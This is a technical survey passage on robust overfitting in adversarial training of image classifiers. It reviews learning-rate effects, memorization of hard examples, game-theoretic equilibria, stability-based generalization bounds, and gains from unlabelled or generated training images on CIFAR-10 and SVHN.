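The timing of the rise in the main experiment suggests that the learning rate is involved. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this by changing only the learning rate schedule. Without a cut in the rate, robust overfitting did not occur before training ended. When the rate was cut, robust overfitting began immediately, regardless of the epoch, and larger cuts made it worse.

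Their explanation is that smaller updates let the network draw a more intricate boundary around individual training images. To check this, they collected altered training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later versions of the network on them. Without a cut, the later versions classified fewer than 25% of the images correctly. With a cut, the later versions classified most of the images correctly, but this did not make the network more robust on test images.

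This memorization could be useless without being harmful, so Wang and colleagues also had to explain why the robust test error rises. They rely on a distinction between robust features, which still indicate the class after an attack, and non-robust ones, such as faint textures that help classify unaltered images but that an evader can change.

Suppose the evader adds a faint dog-like texture to a training photograph of a cat, and the network memorizes the altered photograph as a cat. The network now associates dog-like texture with cats, so the evader can make it classify a new photograph of a dog as a cat by adding more dog-like texture. Before that, the evader would have had to add a cat-like texture, which is harder to do to a picture of a dog.

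This account predicts that if the network often mistook altered training images of cats for dogs before the cut, it should increasingly mistake altered test images of dogs for cats afterwards. Wang and colleagues found this reversed pattern across the classes of CIFAR-10. The correlation rose steadily after the cut and stayed near zero without one. This is good evidence for their mechanism, because memorization alone gives no reason to expect the errors to reverse direction.

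They also found that robust overfitting was most severe when the evader could change pixel values by about 10 levels, and milder for smaller or larger limits. A weak evader gives the network few misleading textures to memorize, and a very strong one makes the textures too hard to memorize.

However, robust overfitting can occur without a sharp cut in the learning rate. On SVHN, Rice and colleagues saw it begin before any cut, but they had started training at a rate of 0.01, which CIFAR-10 training reaches after its first cut. It also occurred on CIFAR-10 when they lowered the rate gradually. These results suggest that robust overfitting depends on whether the rate is low, however it gets there. Keeping the rate high throughout isn't a good remedy, because the lowest robust test error comes just after a sharp cut. Each smoother schedule had a higher minimum error.

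Before the cut, the learner could still lower its robust training error and fails to do so only because its updates are too coarse. The balance that Wang and colleagues describe between the two players in this period is therefore not an equilibrium of the empirical game. The cut moves the network closer to a solution of that game, and the network then performs worse on fresh data. The training procedure therefore affects the gap mainly by determining how close the network gets to that solution.

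Their remedy, ReBAT, is meant to keep the learner from overpowering the evader. It cuts the learning rate by less, and it penalizes the network when its predictions differ from those of a second network, whose weights are a running average of the first one's past weights. A variant, ReBAT++, also gives the evader a larger limit after the cut.

### Which examples do the damage

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) measured how much a network can memorize under attack by giving every CIFAR-10 training image a random label. A network trained with TRADES still reached nearly 100% accuracy on the attacked training images. Nobody can predict random labels on fresh images, so with ten classes the test error must be about 90%. A generalization bound that depends only on the type of network and the sample size has to cover this case, so it must allow a gap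 of about 90 points.

Plain adversarial training failed to converge on the random labels. Dong and colleagues traced this to its gradients, which change abruptly when the weights move slightly. Training succeeded when they began with unaltered images and phased in the attacked ones, so the network had enough capacity to fit the labels.

They also compared networks trained on true and random labels to see whether common measures of complexity track the robust generalization gap. The sum of absolute weights, which Yin and colleagues had penalized on MNIST, did not track the gap, and some networks trained on random labels scored as simpler than networks trained on true ones. The most reliable measure was flatness, which is how little the loss on attacked images changes when the weights move in a random direction.

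Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the hardest training images. Some photographs lie close to the boundary between two classes, and the evader can push them to a point where a confident answer is no longer appropriate. The network is still trained to give the original label with full confidence, so it eventually memorizes what is in effect a wrong label. Dong and colleagues also report that largely the same images were hard for two networks trained from different random starts, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between the networks' losses, where 1 means identical orderings. This shows that difficulty is a property of the images, but not that memorizing the hard ones causes robust overfitting.

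Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, tested that step by removing images during training and reached the opposite conclusion. Removing images with a large loss at epoch 100, before robust overfitting began, did not prevent it. Robust overfitting disappeared when they left out images with a small loss from the start. The harmful images were mainly those whose loss had become small only after the learning-rate cut.

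The two accounts are partly compatible. An image that is hard at epoch 90 has a small loss at epoch 150 if the network memorizes it in between, so some of Dong and colleagues' hard images may also be among Yu and colleagues' small-loss images. But removing the very hardest images at epoch 100 did not help, which suggests that they are not the main cause.

The second removal experiment has a different weakness. It leaves out every image whose loss falls below a threshold, which prevents the network from fitting any image more closely than that and so amounts to early stopping for each image separately. The experiment shows that robust overfitting requires a very close fit to some training images, but it provides less evidence about what kind of images they are.

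The remedies reflect the two diagnoses. Dong and colleagues use temporal ensembling, which averages the network's past predictions for each image and penalizes it for departing from that average. This prevents the network from becoming fully confident about hard images. Yu and colleagues keep the small-loss images, because robust learning needs a large sample, but make them harder to fit, for example by perturbing the network's weights in a way that raises the loss on those images. Dong and colleagues had found the same drawback in a method that filters out suspect images, which reduced robust overfitting but gave a less robust network than temporal ensembling did.

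### Fitting the sample without becoming robust

Adversarially trained networks typically do well on unaltered test images and on attacked training images, but badly on attacked test images. According to *Towards Understanding Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023), one reason to expect this combination is that a classifier with these properties needs few weights.

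They start with an accurate but fragile classifier and override it near the training examples:

- If an input lies within the evader's reach r of a training example, give that example's label.
- Otherwise, give the fragile classifier's answer.

The robust training error is zero because the overrides cover every change the evader can make to the training examples. The overrides never contradict one another if examples of different classes are always more than 2r apart. This separation also ensures that an unaltered test input inside an override gets the correct label, so accuracy on unaltered data doesn't suffer. An attacked test input usually lies outside all the overrides, where the classifier is as fragile as before.

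Li and Li prove that a neural network can approximate this classifier by adding weights to the fragile one. It needs about as many extra weights as Li and colleagues had found sufficient to fit the training set robustly. Li and colleagues had also proved an exponential lower bound on the network size needed for robustness on fresh data when a flat boundary can separate the classes. Li and Li extend this bound to well-separated classes that a network of moderate size can classify accurately.

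Training won't necessarily find a simple solution just because one exists. Li and Li also analyse adversarial training of a two-layer convolutional network on artificial data, in which one patch of each input carries the signal for its class. They prove that the network passes through three phases and ends up memorizing the training examples, so that it is robust on them but not on new ones.

This explains how the gap can be so large, but not why robust test error rises late in training. Adding the overrides leaves the fragile classifier's answers elsewhere unchanged, so memorizing the sample should do almost no harm on fresh data. Real networks are also more robust than the fragile classifier. At the end of training on CIFAR-10, they still withstand about half of the attacks on test images. The mechanism Wang and colleagues propose is more relevant, because under it, memorizing one image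 changes a network's answers on others.

### When the players never settle

Game theory suggests another way the procedure could go wrong. In *alternating best responses*, each player repeatedly makes the best reply to the other's latest move. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that this process may never converge, even for linear classifiers.

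Consider a feature that averages +0.3 in positive examples and −0.3 in negative ones, and an evader who can shift it by 0.5. The play goes like this:

1. The learner gives the feature a positive weight.
2. The evader lowers it in positive examples and raises it in negative ones, so the averages become −0.2 and +0.2.
3. The learner refits the classifier to the altered data and gives the feature a negative weight.
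4. The evader shifts the feature the other way, so the averages become +0.8 and −0.8, and the learner returns to a positive weight.

This continues indefinitely. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight changes sign in this way for every feature whose average the evader can push past zero. If there are enough such features and the penalty on the weights is large enough, the learner keeps relying on them and the classifier as a whole never converges.

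The example does have a Nash equilibrium, in which the evader shifts the feature by only 0.3, making both averages zero, and the learner gives the feature no weight. Balcan and colleagues prove that all Nash equilibria of their game have the same classifier, which ignores every feature of this kind. The evader's strategy resembles the one in Schmidt and colleagues' proof, which moves both Gaussian clouds to the origin.

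This failure probably has little to do with robust overfitting. The game uses the expected loss on the true distribution, so there is no sample to overfit. The learner also refits completely to each set of altered examples, whereas adversarial training makes a small update and then computes a new attack. In this linear game, the loss under the best attack is a convex function of the weights, so small updates of suitably decreasing size converge. A falling learning rate would therefore stop the cycling here, whereas in deep networks it leads to robust overfitting.

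### An evader that maximizes the wrong quantity

In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) attribute the gap to the smooth loss that replaces the 0-or-1 robust loss during training. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error (up to a constant factor), so a learner who makes it small also makes the error small. But an evader who makes it large is not guaranteed to cause an error.

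Suppose there are ten classes and the evader can choose between two alterations of an image. The first leaves the network with 11% probability on the correct class and at most 10% on any other. The second leaves 49% on the correct class and puts 51% on a wrong one. The cross-entropy is 2.2 for the first and 0.7 for the second, so an evader who maximizes cross-entropy picks the first. The network still classifies that image correctly, whereas the second alteration would have caused an error.

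Robey and colleagues therefore give the players different objectives, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The learner still minimizes cross-entropy, but the evader maximizes the margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. A positive margin means an error. The evader runs a separate attack towards each wrong class and keeps the best result, which takes nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10 instead of one. The new attack works well for testing networks. On nine highly ranked robust networks, its estimates of robust accuracy were within 0.2 points of those from AutoAttack, a widely used combination of four attacks.

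Robey and colleagues also report that training against this evader eliminates robust overfitting. The table below gives the robust test error of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 under two test attacks, a 40-step projected gradient descent (PGD) attack and APGD, a version that adjusts its own step size:

| Training | PGD: best version | PGD: at the end | APGD: best version | APGD: at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
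| Plain adversarial training | 54.1% | 60.6% | 55.6% | 57.4% |
| Training against the margin, 10 steps | 54.8% | 55.0% | 55.7% | 55.9% |
| Training against the margin, 20 steps | 50.8% | 51.3% | 54.7% | 54.8% |

The late rise in error almost disappears. With ten attack steps, though, the network is no more robust than one from plain adversarial training stopped early. The 20-step version is about one point better under APGD and three points better under PGD, but each attack takes twice as many steps, and the table has no plain network trained with 20 steps for comparison. APGD also found fewer errors than PGD on the final plain network, so it must have missed some, and the 57.4% figure is too low.

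These results don't establish that the wrong objective causes robust overfitting. Training against a stronger evader also makes the training images harder to fit, which would reduce robust overfitting on Wang and colleagues' account. ReBAT and temporal ensembling largely remove robust overfitting with an evader that still maximizes cross-entropy, so correcting the evader's objective isn't necessary for that. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the argument but claims only that the method's robustness on CIFAR-10 is competitive.

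### What the remedies gain over stopping early

Wang and colleagues compared the main remedies on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18, using AutoAttack as the test. They chose the best version of each network on held-out images. Converted to robust test error, their results are:

| Training method | Best version | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.5% | 57.7% |
| Weight averaging | 50.1% | 56.2% |
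| Distillation with weight averaging | 50.2% | 50.6% |
| Temporal ensembling (Dong and colleagues) | 49.9% | 50.9% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 49.9% | 50.2% |
| Raising the loss of small-loss images (Yu and colleagues) | 49.3% | 49.7% |
| ReBAT | 48.9% | 48.8% |
| ReBAT++ | 48.5% | 48.6% |

Plain adversarial training has an error of 52.5% when stopped early, and every remedy's lowest error is below that. The remedies therefore make the network more robust on fresh data, as well as making the training images harder to fit. But the improvement is modest. ReBAT's final error is 8.9 points lower than that of plain training run to the end, and early stopping alone would have achieved 5.2 of those points.

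Weight averaging uses a running average of the network's past weights, which tends to lie in a flatter region where small changes to the weights affect the loss less. It improves the best version by 2.4 points but does little to prevent the late rise, because the average eventually includes the overfitted weights. Distillation, in which the network also learns from the softer predictions of other trained networks, mostly prevents that rise. Adversarial weight perturbation promotes flatness more directly by shifting the weights in a direction that increases the loss before computing each update. The networks it produces are almost as robust at the end of training as at their best.

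The differences among the later rows are too small to support a firm ranking. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so each figure has a standard error of about half a point. The comparison also comes from ReBAT's own designers. Some of the gains come with lower accuracy on unaltered images. At the end of training, the error on these images is about 15% for plain adversarial training, 18% for ReBAT and 21% for ReBAT++.

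ReBAT does change the effect of longer training. When Wang and colleagues combined it with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, extending training from 200 to 500 epochs lowered the robust test error from 49.8% to 48.7%. With weight averaging and CutMix, the error stayed at about 50.3%.

On a larger network, ReBAT lowers the final robust test error from 54.1% to 45.2%, and adding CutMix lowers it to 44.3%. Early stopping accounts for 6 points of this roughly 10-point drop. An evader can still defeat the network on more than four in ten test images, even after robust overfitting has almost disappeared.

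## Which part of the equilibrium has to carry over

Solving the game on a training sample yields a classifier, a strategy for the evader and a payoff. Any one of these can carry over to fresh data when the others don't, and the four views partly disagree because they concern different parts of the solution. Meunier and colleagues' minimax theorem concerns the payoff, and the 2e argument covers the classifier and the evader's strategy as a pair. Robust overfitting and the lower bounds of Schmidt and colleagues concern only the classifier.

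### Three tests of the same solution

As before, F(h, a) is the payoff on the data distribution when the learner plays h and the evader follows the rule a. Let (h\*, a\*) be an equilibrium of the empirical game. Write V for the value of the population game, which is the lowest robust test error of any classifier in H, and Vₙ for the lowest robust training error. The three tests are then:

- For the value, |Vₙ − V|.
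- For the classifier, R(h\*) − V, where R(h\*) = max over a of F(h\*, a). This is the excess robust error.
- For the pair, max over a of F(h\*, a) − min over h of F(h, a\*). This is the duality gap, which adds up what the two players could gain by each changing strategy alone.

The malware detector with a single threshold shows how they can differ. Benign files score between 0 and 0.4, malware scores between 0.6 and 1, and the lowest malware score in the sample is 0.70. Each row below gives an exact equilibrium on that sample, with no errors.

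| Evader can lower scores by | Threshold | Evader's rule | Error in the value | Excess robust error | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.55 | lower all malware fully | 0 | 12.5 points | 12.5 points |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | lower all malware fully | 6.25 points | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | lower only the training files | 6.25 points | 0 | 6.25 points |

In the first row, the value is exactly right because the threshold 0.43 has no robust error on fresh data, but the learner chose a different threshold. In the second row, the game looks easier on the sample than on the distribution, but no threshold does better than 0.40.

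The second and third rows have the same detector. The evader's rule leaves fresh files unchanged, so a learner who expected it could switch to a threshold of 0.5 and make no errors. The whole duality gap comes from this possible improvement, which does not matter to a defender whose real opponents will not follow the rule.

In general,

duality gap = (R(h\*) − V) + (V − min over h of F(h, a\*)).

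Neither bracketed term can be negative, so a small duality gap guarantees a good classifier. A large gap may be due entirely to the evader's strategy being poor.

### A small gap with a poor choice

*What is a Good Metric to Study Generalization of Minimax Learners?* (Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues, 2022) examines the most common of these measures. In the paper, "primal risk" is the learner's loss against the adversary's best reply. In the evasion game with the 0-or-1 loss, primal risk is the robust error, and the robust generalization gap is the difference between its values on the distribution and on the sample.

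In ordinary learning, a small gap is enough to show that a learner who fits the sample as well as possible has chosen well. If ĥ has the lowest training error, then on average

R(ĥ) = Rₙ(ĥ) + gap = min Rₙ + gap ≤ min R + gap.

The last step holds because the best fit to a sample is, on average, at least as good as the best fit to the distribution. Ozdaglar and colleagues show that this step can fail in a game. In their example, the learner picks w between 0 and 1, the adversary picks a number θ, and the loss on a data point z is

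½w² − w · (1 + θ²/(2n²) − zθ).

Here z is noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√n. On fresh data the noise averages out, so the adversary's best choice is θ = 0 and the learner's is w = 1. On a sample, the average noise is slightly off zero, and the adversary can exploit it by picking a large θ. This raises the loss by w·g²/2, where g is n times the average noise and is roughly standard normal. The learner then lowers w to 1 − g²/2, or to 0 if that is negative.

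The retreat raises the learner's average loss on fresh data by about 0.135, where the best possible loss is −0.5. Ozdaglar and colleagues prove a weaker lower bound of 0.02 on the increase. Yet the primal risk on the sample is never below its true value, so the generalization error is zero or negative and does not reflect this increase. The example is artificial, since the loss function changes with n in just the way that stops more data from helping, but it shows that the usual measure can fail to reveal a bad choice.

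They propose measuring the primal gap instead, which is the primal risk minus its lowest possible value. On the distribution, the primal gap is the excess robust error. Its generalization error splits into two parts:

generalization error of the primal gap = generalization error of the primal risk + average of (Vₙ − V).

The second part is the error in the value, which the primal risk leaves out.

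This failure does not arise in evasion, because the evader picks a separate alteration for each example. For any fixed classifier, the average robust error over random samples then equals the robust test error, so Vₙ is on average no higher than V. Ozdaglar and colleagues note that primal risk therefore remains a valid measure for adversarial training. A learner who solves the empirical game exactly has an expected excess robust error no larger than its expected robust generalization gap. The problem could return if the evader had to use one change everywhere, such as a single sticker that must fool a camera on every road sign, because the evader could then tune the sticker to quirks of the sample.

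Their bounds also depend on whether the adversary chooses separately for each example. Suppose that replacing one training example moves each player's final strategy by at most ε on average. When the adversary does choose separately, the generalization error of the primal risk is at most Lε, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the learner's weights. For other games, their main bound on the primal gap is

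√(4LℓC²) · √ε + Lε + 4L′C′/√n.

The bound requires a smooth loss that is concave in the adversary's move. ℓ limits how fast the loss's gradient changes, and L′ limits how fast the loss itself changes with the adversary's move. C and C′ measure how far from zero the adversary's best replies can lie on the distribution and on the sample, respectively, so a more powerful adversary makes the bound worse. If ε shrinks like 1/n, making the leading terms ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data, while making Lε ten times smaller takes only ten times as much. The results extend to losses that are not concave, but only if some algorithm finds near-best replies that change in a controlled way when the learner's weights or the data change.

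### An opponent who knows the method but not the result

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems*, distinguish two versions of the duality gap. Let ĥ and â be the strategies that training produces, which vary with the sample. The weak version averages over samples before either player deviates, and the strong version averages afterwards:

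weak: max over a of E[F(ĥ, a)] − min over h of E[F(h, â)]

strong, on average: E[ max over a of F(ĥ, a) − min over h of F(h, â) ]

In the weak version, the evader knows how the learner trains but must choose one rule for all the classifiers that training might produce. In the strong version, the evader chooses its rule after seeing the trained classifier. The weak gap is never larger than the average strong gap, and it can be far smaller.

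The 300-input class from the case for mixtures is an extreme example, with an average strong gap of about 27 points when the learner picks at random among the classifiers with no robust training error. The weak gap is nearly zero because no single rule fools many of these classifiers. A spammer who can test messages against the deployed filter faces only one classifier, so the weak gap would be badly misleading.

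This matters because most of the bounds that Lei and colleagues list for non-convex games concern the weak measure. They also argue that an earlier analysis, presented as bounding primal risk, implies bounds only on the weak measure. That objection has less force for evasion, because Ozdaglar and colleagues bound primal risk directly when the evader chooses separately for each example and the trained weights are stable.

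### Replacing one training example

All these bounds rest on algorithmic stability, which measures how much the result of training changes when one example changes. Let A(S) be the classifier trained on the sample S, and let Sᵢ be the same sample with example zᵢ replaced by a fresh one. Since A(Sᵢ) never saw zᵢ, that example serves as a fair test for it. Write ℓ for the highest loss that the evader can cause on an example. The expected gap is then

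(1/n) Σᵢ E[ ℓ(A(Sᵢ), zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S), zᵢ) ].

If replacing one training example never changes the expected loss on any example by more than ε, the gap is at most ε. This argument needs only the network that training selects to generalize, not every network in H, so it could succeed where uniform convergence gives a vacuous bound.

Ozdaglar and colleagues show that if the loss on every altered input changes by at most L times the distance the weights move, the same limit holds for the highest loss over all alterations, so it is enough to show that the weights barely move. The 0-or-1 robust loss has no such limit, because a tiny change in the weights can turn a correct answer into an error. The bounds therefore apply to the smooth training loss and limit the robust error only indirectly.

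Worst-case stability is also stricter than necessary. If the lowest malware score in a sample is 0.70, replacing another file with one that scores 0.60 lowers the highest safe threshold from 0.55 to 0.45. This changes the robust loss on a file that scores 0.65 from 1 to 0, however large the sample. The rule that picks the highest safe threshold is therefore unstable in the worst case, but 149 malware examples are enough to keep its robust test error to 1% with 95% confidence.

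*Train simultaneously, generalize better* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) studies how stability depends on the training algorithm. In gradient descent ascent, each player repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that improves its own payoff. If the loss is strongly convex in the learner's weights and strongly concave in the adversary's, the bound on the gap is proportional to 1/n. The bound doesn't grow with training time, because the curvature keeps the results from two nearly identical samples close together.

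Without strong curvature, the bound after T steps of size α is proportional to

α · (1 + α²ℓ²)^(T/2) / n.

With αℓ = 0.1, the middle factor is about 145 after 1,000 steps and about 21,000 after 2,000. Farnia and Ozdaglar show that this exponential growth occurs in one special case. It arises most simply with the payoff wθ, where each pair of steps rotates the players around the equilibrium and pushes them slightly outwards, so the difference between two runs grows in the same way. The proximal point method instead chooses each new pair of strategies by solving the game with a penalty for moving far from the old pair, and its excess risk shrinks like 1/√n.

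For non-convex games, they also found that updating both players together at similar rates could generalize better than finding the adversary's best reply before each update. The evidence is from bounds and experiments on image generators. Using this approach for evasion would be risky, because weak attacks during training can leave a network vulnerable to stronger ones.

### Why the robust loss makes the bound weaker

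The standard bounds assume that the gradient changes gradually as the weights move. The robust loss breaks this assumption even if the loss for each fixed alteration is smooth, because the worst alteration can switch suddenly. Suppose a model has one weight w and the evader has two alterations, with losses w and −w, so the robust loss is |w|. Two training runs at w = 0.001 and w = −0.001 have opposite gradients, so one step of size 0.1 takes them to −0.099 and 0.099, about a hundred times as far apart as before.

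Lei and colleagues prove bounds that allow such jumps, at the cost of a slower rate. For non-convex games, the bounds on the weak measure grow like

T^(cL/(cL+1)) / n with a smooth loss,

T^(2cρ/(2cρ+3)) / n^((2cρ+1)/(2cρ+3)) without smoothness,

where c sets the step size, L now measures smoothness, and ρ measures how far the game is from convex-concave. If cL and cρ are both 1, these are √T/n and T^0.4/n^0.6. For 50,000 images and 78,000 updates, roughly 200 passes in batches of 128, they come to 0.006 and 0.14 before multiplying by unknown constants. A hundred times more data would divide the first by 100 but the second by only 16.

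According to Ozdaglar and colleagues, Xing and colleagues used stability in 2021 to bound what is essentially the primal risk for adversarial training. A bound that grows with training time fits the general finding that long adversarial training can do harm, but an upper bound doesn't imply that the gap must rise. The timing also fits this explanation poorly, because robust overfitting typically starts just after engineers cut the step size, and smaller steps should slow the separation of two runs.

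### Image generators that win by memorizing

A payoff can also carry over because the opponent in the game is weak. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* for a game between two networks. The generator learns to turn random noise into realistic images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish those images from real ones. The generator wins if the discriminator can do no better than guess.

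If the discriminator has p adjustable weights, a sample of order p·log(p/ε)/ε², ignoring other factors, is enough for the payoff on the sample to be within ε of its true value. As in other uniform convergence arguments, this holds because there are not too many distinct discriminators. But a generator that only reproduces that many training images, each with equal probability, also achieves a payoff within ε of a perfect generator's against every such discriminator. It has learned nothing about the other images in the distribution, and giving the discriminator more real images doesn't help, because the discriminator is too small to detect the difference.

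A discriminator with unlimited capacity causes the opposite problem. It can separate two samples from the same high-dimensional distribution because they share no images. Ozdaglar and colleagues use this to show that even a perfect generator can look bad on the sample, so the value of the game doesn't carry over.

The warning applies to evasion whenever the learner plays against a restricted evader. Suppose a spam filter catches ten known rewordings of every message but no others. Its error against an evader limited to those ten is zero on both the sample and new mail, so the generalization gap is zero. But a spammer who finds an eleventh rewording gets every message through. Generalization against the evader in the game is therefore useful only if that evader is at least as strong as the real one.

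### Which equilibria exist for deep networks

It is easier to show that an equilibrium exists on a finite dataset than to show that it carries over to the data distribution. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* considers networks of fixed width and depth with bounded weights, a continuous loss, and an evader who can move each training input by up to a fixed distance. Under these conditions, a Stackelberg equilibrium exists whichever player moves first. A Nash equilibrium exists if both players may randomize, but may not exist if each must make a single choice.

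The payoff is highest for the evader when the learner moves first, and lowest when the evader does. A small example, with 1 added to each payoff to turn them into error rates, shows that the difference can be large:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 100% | 50% |
| Classifier B | 0% | 100% |

If the learner moves first, the error is 100%. If the evader moves first, its best choice is attack 2, and the error is 50%. If both randomize, the error is about 67%. Every pair of single choices therefore has a duality gap of at least 50 points. So a large duality gap for a deep network may mean only that no equilibrium in single choices exists.

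Knowing that an equilibrium exists also does little to identify the network the learner will get. If the loss is the margin, the network at the learner-first equilibrium has the highest robust accuracy in its class. But under the 0-or-1 loss, if no training image is exactly on the edge between success and failure, every network with nearly the same weights as an equilibrium network is also an equilibrium choice. Like the malware thresholds, these networks can tie in the game and still behave differently. In one experiment on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, retraining a small network while limiting changes in its weights to 3% raised ordinary accuracy from 72.2% to 75.4% and left robust accuracy at about 40.1%.

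Two other results apply to single networks without randomization, but neither transfers easily to evasion. Arora and colleagues show that a generator with roughly p² weights can reach an approximate equilibrium with a discriminator that always outputs ½. This generator combines many smaller ones, and its output may still lack diversity.

Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* that two large networks can be in approximate equilibrium against smaller opponents. They assume that the payoff is linear in each player's function or distribution, but the usual classification losses are not. For large networks with a million weights and a tolerance of 0.1, the guarantee covers only opponents with on the order of 100 weights, ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor.

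### The measure for a deployed classifier

A defender who faces evasion after deployment should judge the deployed classifier by its robust test error, measured against an evader who responds anew to each input. In the notation above, this is R(ĥ), the population primal risk with the 0-1 loss. The classifier is the only part of the computed equilibrium that the defender deploys, so the quality of the evader's computed strategy shouldn't affect the evaluation.

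The robust generalization gap helps explain why a classifier fails, but it is a poor basis for choosing one, since even a useless detector can have a small gap. The excess robust error ranks detectors from the same class correctly, because it subtracts the same V from each. It also shows how much a better choice within the class could reduce robust error, but the defender rarely knows V. An engineer can estimate R(ĥ) without knowing V by attacking held-out examples, though an imperfect attack may understate it.

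## Whether more data closes the gap

If adversarially trained networks fail on new images because the training sample is too small, adding images should lower the robust test error even when nothing else changes. Several groups have tried this on CIFAR-10, where plain adversarial training on the 50,000 training images had left a gap of about 50 points. They lacked a large set of extra labelled photographs, so they used unlabelled ones and, later, images from generative models.

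### Why unlabelled examples help

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) studies self-training on the two Gaussian clouds of Schmidt and colleagues. A learner with few labels trains an ordinary classifier, uses it to guess the labels of many unlabelled examples, and then trains again on those guesses. The first classifier only has to be accurate on unaltered inputs, which on the clouds takes far fewer examples than robustness does.

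In the earlier example with 10,000 coordinates, σ = 6 and r = 0.5, a classifier trained on one labelled example had an ordinary error of 0.3%. At that error rate, it has about a 95% chance of labelling 16 new examples all correctly. If it does, averaging those 16 examples gives a classifier with a robust error of about 0.6%, the same as with 16 true labels.

For the general result, suppose that n₀ labelled examples are enough for an ordinary error of at most 1/3. When the dimension d is large enough, Carmon and colleagues prove that either of these brings the expected robust error down to 0.1%:

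- 4r²·√(d·n₀) labelled examples, or
- n₀ labelled examples and 288r²·√(d·n₀) unlabelled ones.

The second option uses 72 times as many inputs, but that factor doesn't grow with the dimension. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues still holds, since the number of inputs grows like √d with both options, but the extra inputs don't need labels.

Wrong guesses do limited damage, because the noise still averages out as examples accumulate. If a share q of the guessed labels is wrong, the signal in the average is multiplied by 1 − 2q. With a third of the labels wrong, a third of the signal is left, so the learner needs roughly nine times as many examples. Irrelevant inputs also increase the number needed: if half of the unlabelled examples are pure noise, the learner needs twice as many relevant ones and four times as many in total.

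In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) independently proved a similar result for a simple statistical model. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with only 4,000 labels, adding unlabelled images raised robust accuracy by 21.7 points, more than 95% of the gain from adding the same number of labelled images.

### Extra photographs

For their main experiment, Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that contains CIFAR-10. They used a classifier to pick pictures that seemed to belong to the ten classes and removed any close to a test image. Training with these pictures lowered the robust test error of a wide residual network from 44.6% to 37.5% and its error on unaltered images from 15.1% to 10.3%. The pictures did not improve robustness without adversarial training. An ordinary network trained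 on the same data misclassified 3.6% of unaltered test images and all of the attacked ones.

SVHN, the house-number dataset, allows a cleaner comparison because its 531,000 extra images come with true labels, which the researchers could hide or reveal. The evader could change each pixel value by up to 4 levels out of 255:

| Training images | Robust test error | Error on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
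| 73,000 labelled | 24.7% | 5.3% |
| The same plus 531,000 without labels | 14.0% | 2.9% |
| The same plus 531,000 with labels | 13.6% | 2.5% |

Nearly all the benefit came from the images rather than the labels. The extra images also reduced the network's error on unaltered inputs by about the same proportion as its error under attack, and by a larger proportion on CIFAR-10. So the network learned at least partly about the classes in general from these images.

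Extra images can also prevent robust overfitting late in training. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, trained a wide residual network with the standard tenfold cut in the learning rate. The cut brought on the usual robust overfitting when they used only the CIFAR-10 training set, but not when they added 500,000 images from Tiny Images. The cut is therefore harmful only when the network trains repeatedly on a small set of images.

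### Images made from the training set

Tiny Images is no longer available because it contained offensive pictures. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) replaced it with a generative model trained on the same 50,000 images as the classifier. They drew a million new images from the model, labelled them with an ordinary classifier, and ran adversarial training on the real and generated images together. Their best generator was a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a picture step by step.

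Later work followed the same recipe with better generators, more images and longer training. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8 levels per pixel value:

| Training | Generated images | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| Best result without extra data before 2021 | none | 42.9% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, CutMix and weight averaging | none | 39.9% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 1 million | 36.4% |
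| Rebuffi and colleagues, CutMix and weight averaging | 1 million | 35.8% |
| Gowal and colleagues, five times as many training epochs | 100 million | 33.9% |

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, brought the error down to 29.3% with 50 million images from a newer diffusion model. (This is a different group from the designers of ReBAT.)

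Most of these steps changed more than the number of images. In the second row, a better procedure alone improved the result by 3 points. The gains on other datasets were smaller. On SVHN, with a limit of 8 levels, a million generated images lowered Gowal and colleagues' robust test error from 43.2% to 39.1%. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4 levels, five million generated images lowered it only from 55.6% to 54.7%, and a smaller network hardly improved.

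### Three effects in one experiment

Wang, Pang and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to changing only the amount of data. They kept the network, the learning-rate schedule and the number of weight updates fixed, and varied the number of generated images. Each network trained for the equivalent of 400 passes through CIFAR-10, and AutoAttack supplied the test attacks:

| Generated images | Most robust epoch | Robust test error at that epoch | At the end |
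|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91 | 45.6% | 54.7% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 44.3% | 51.2% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 41.2% | 46.6% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 40.1% | 40.9% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| 1 million | 394 | 36.7% | 36.5% |
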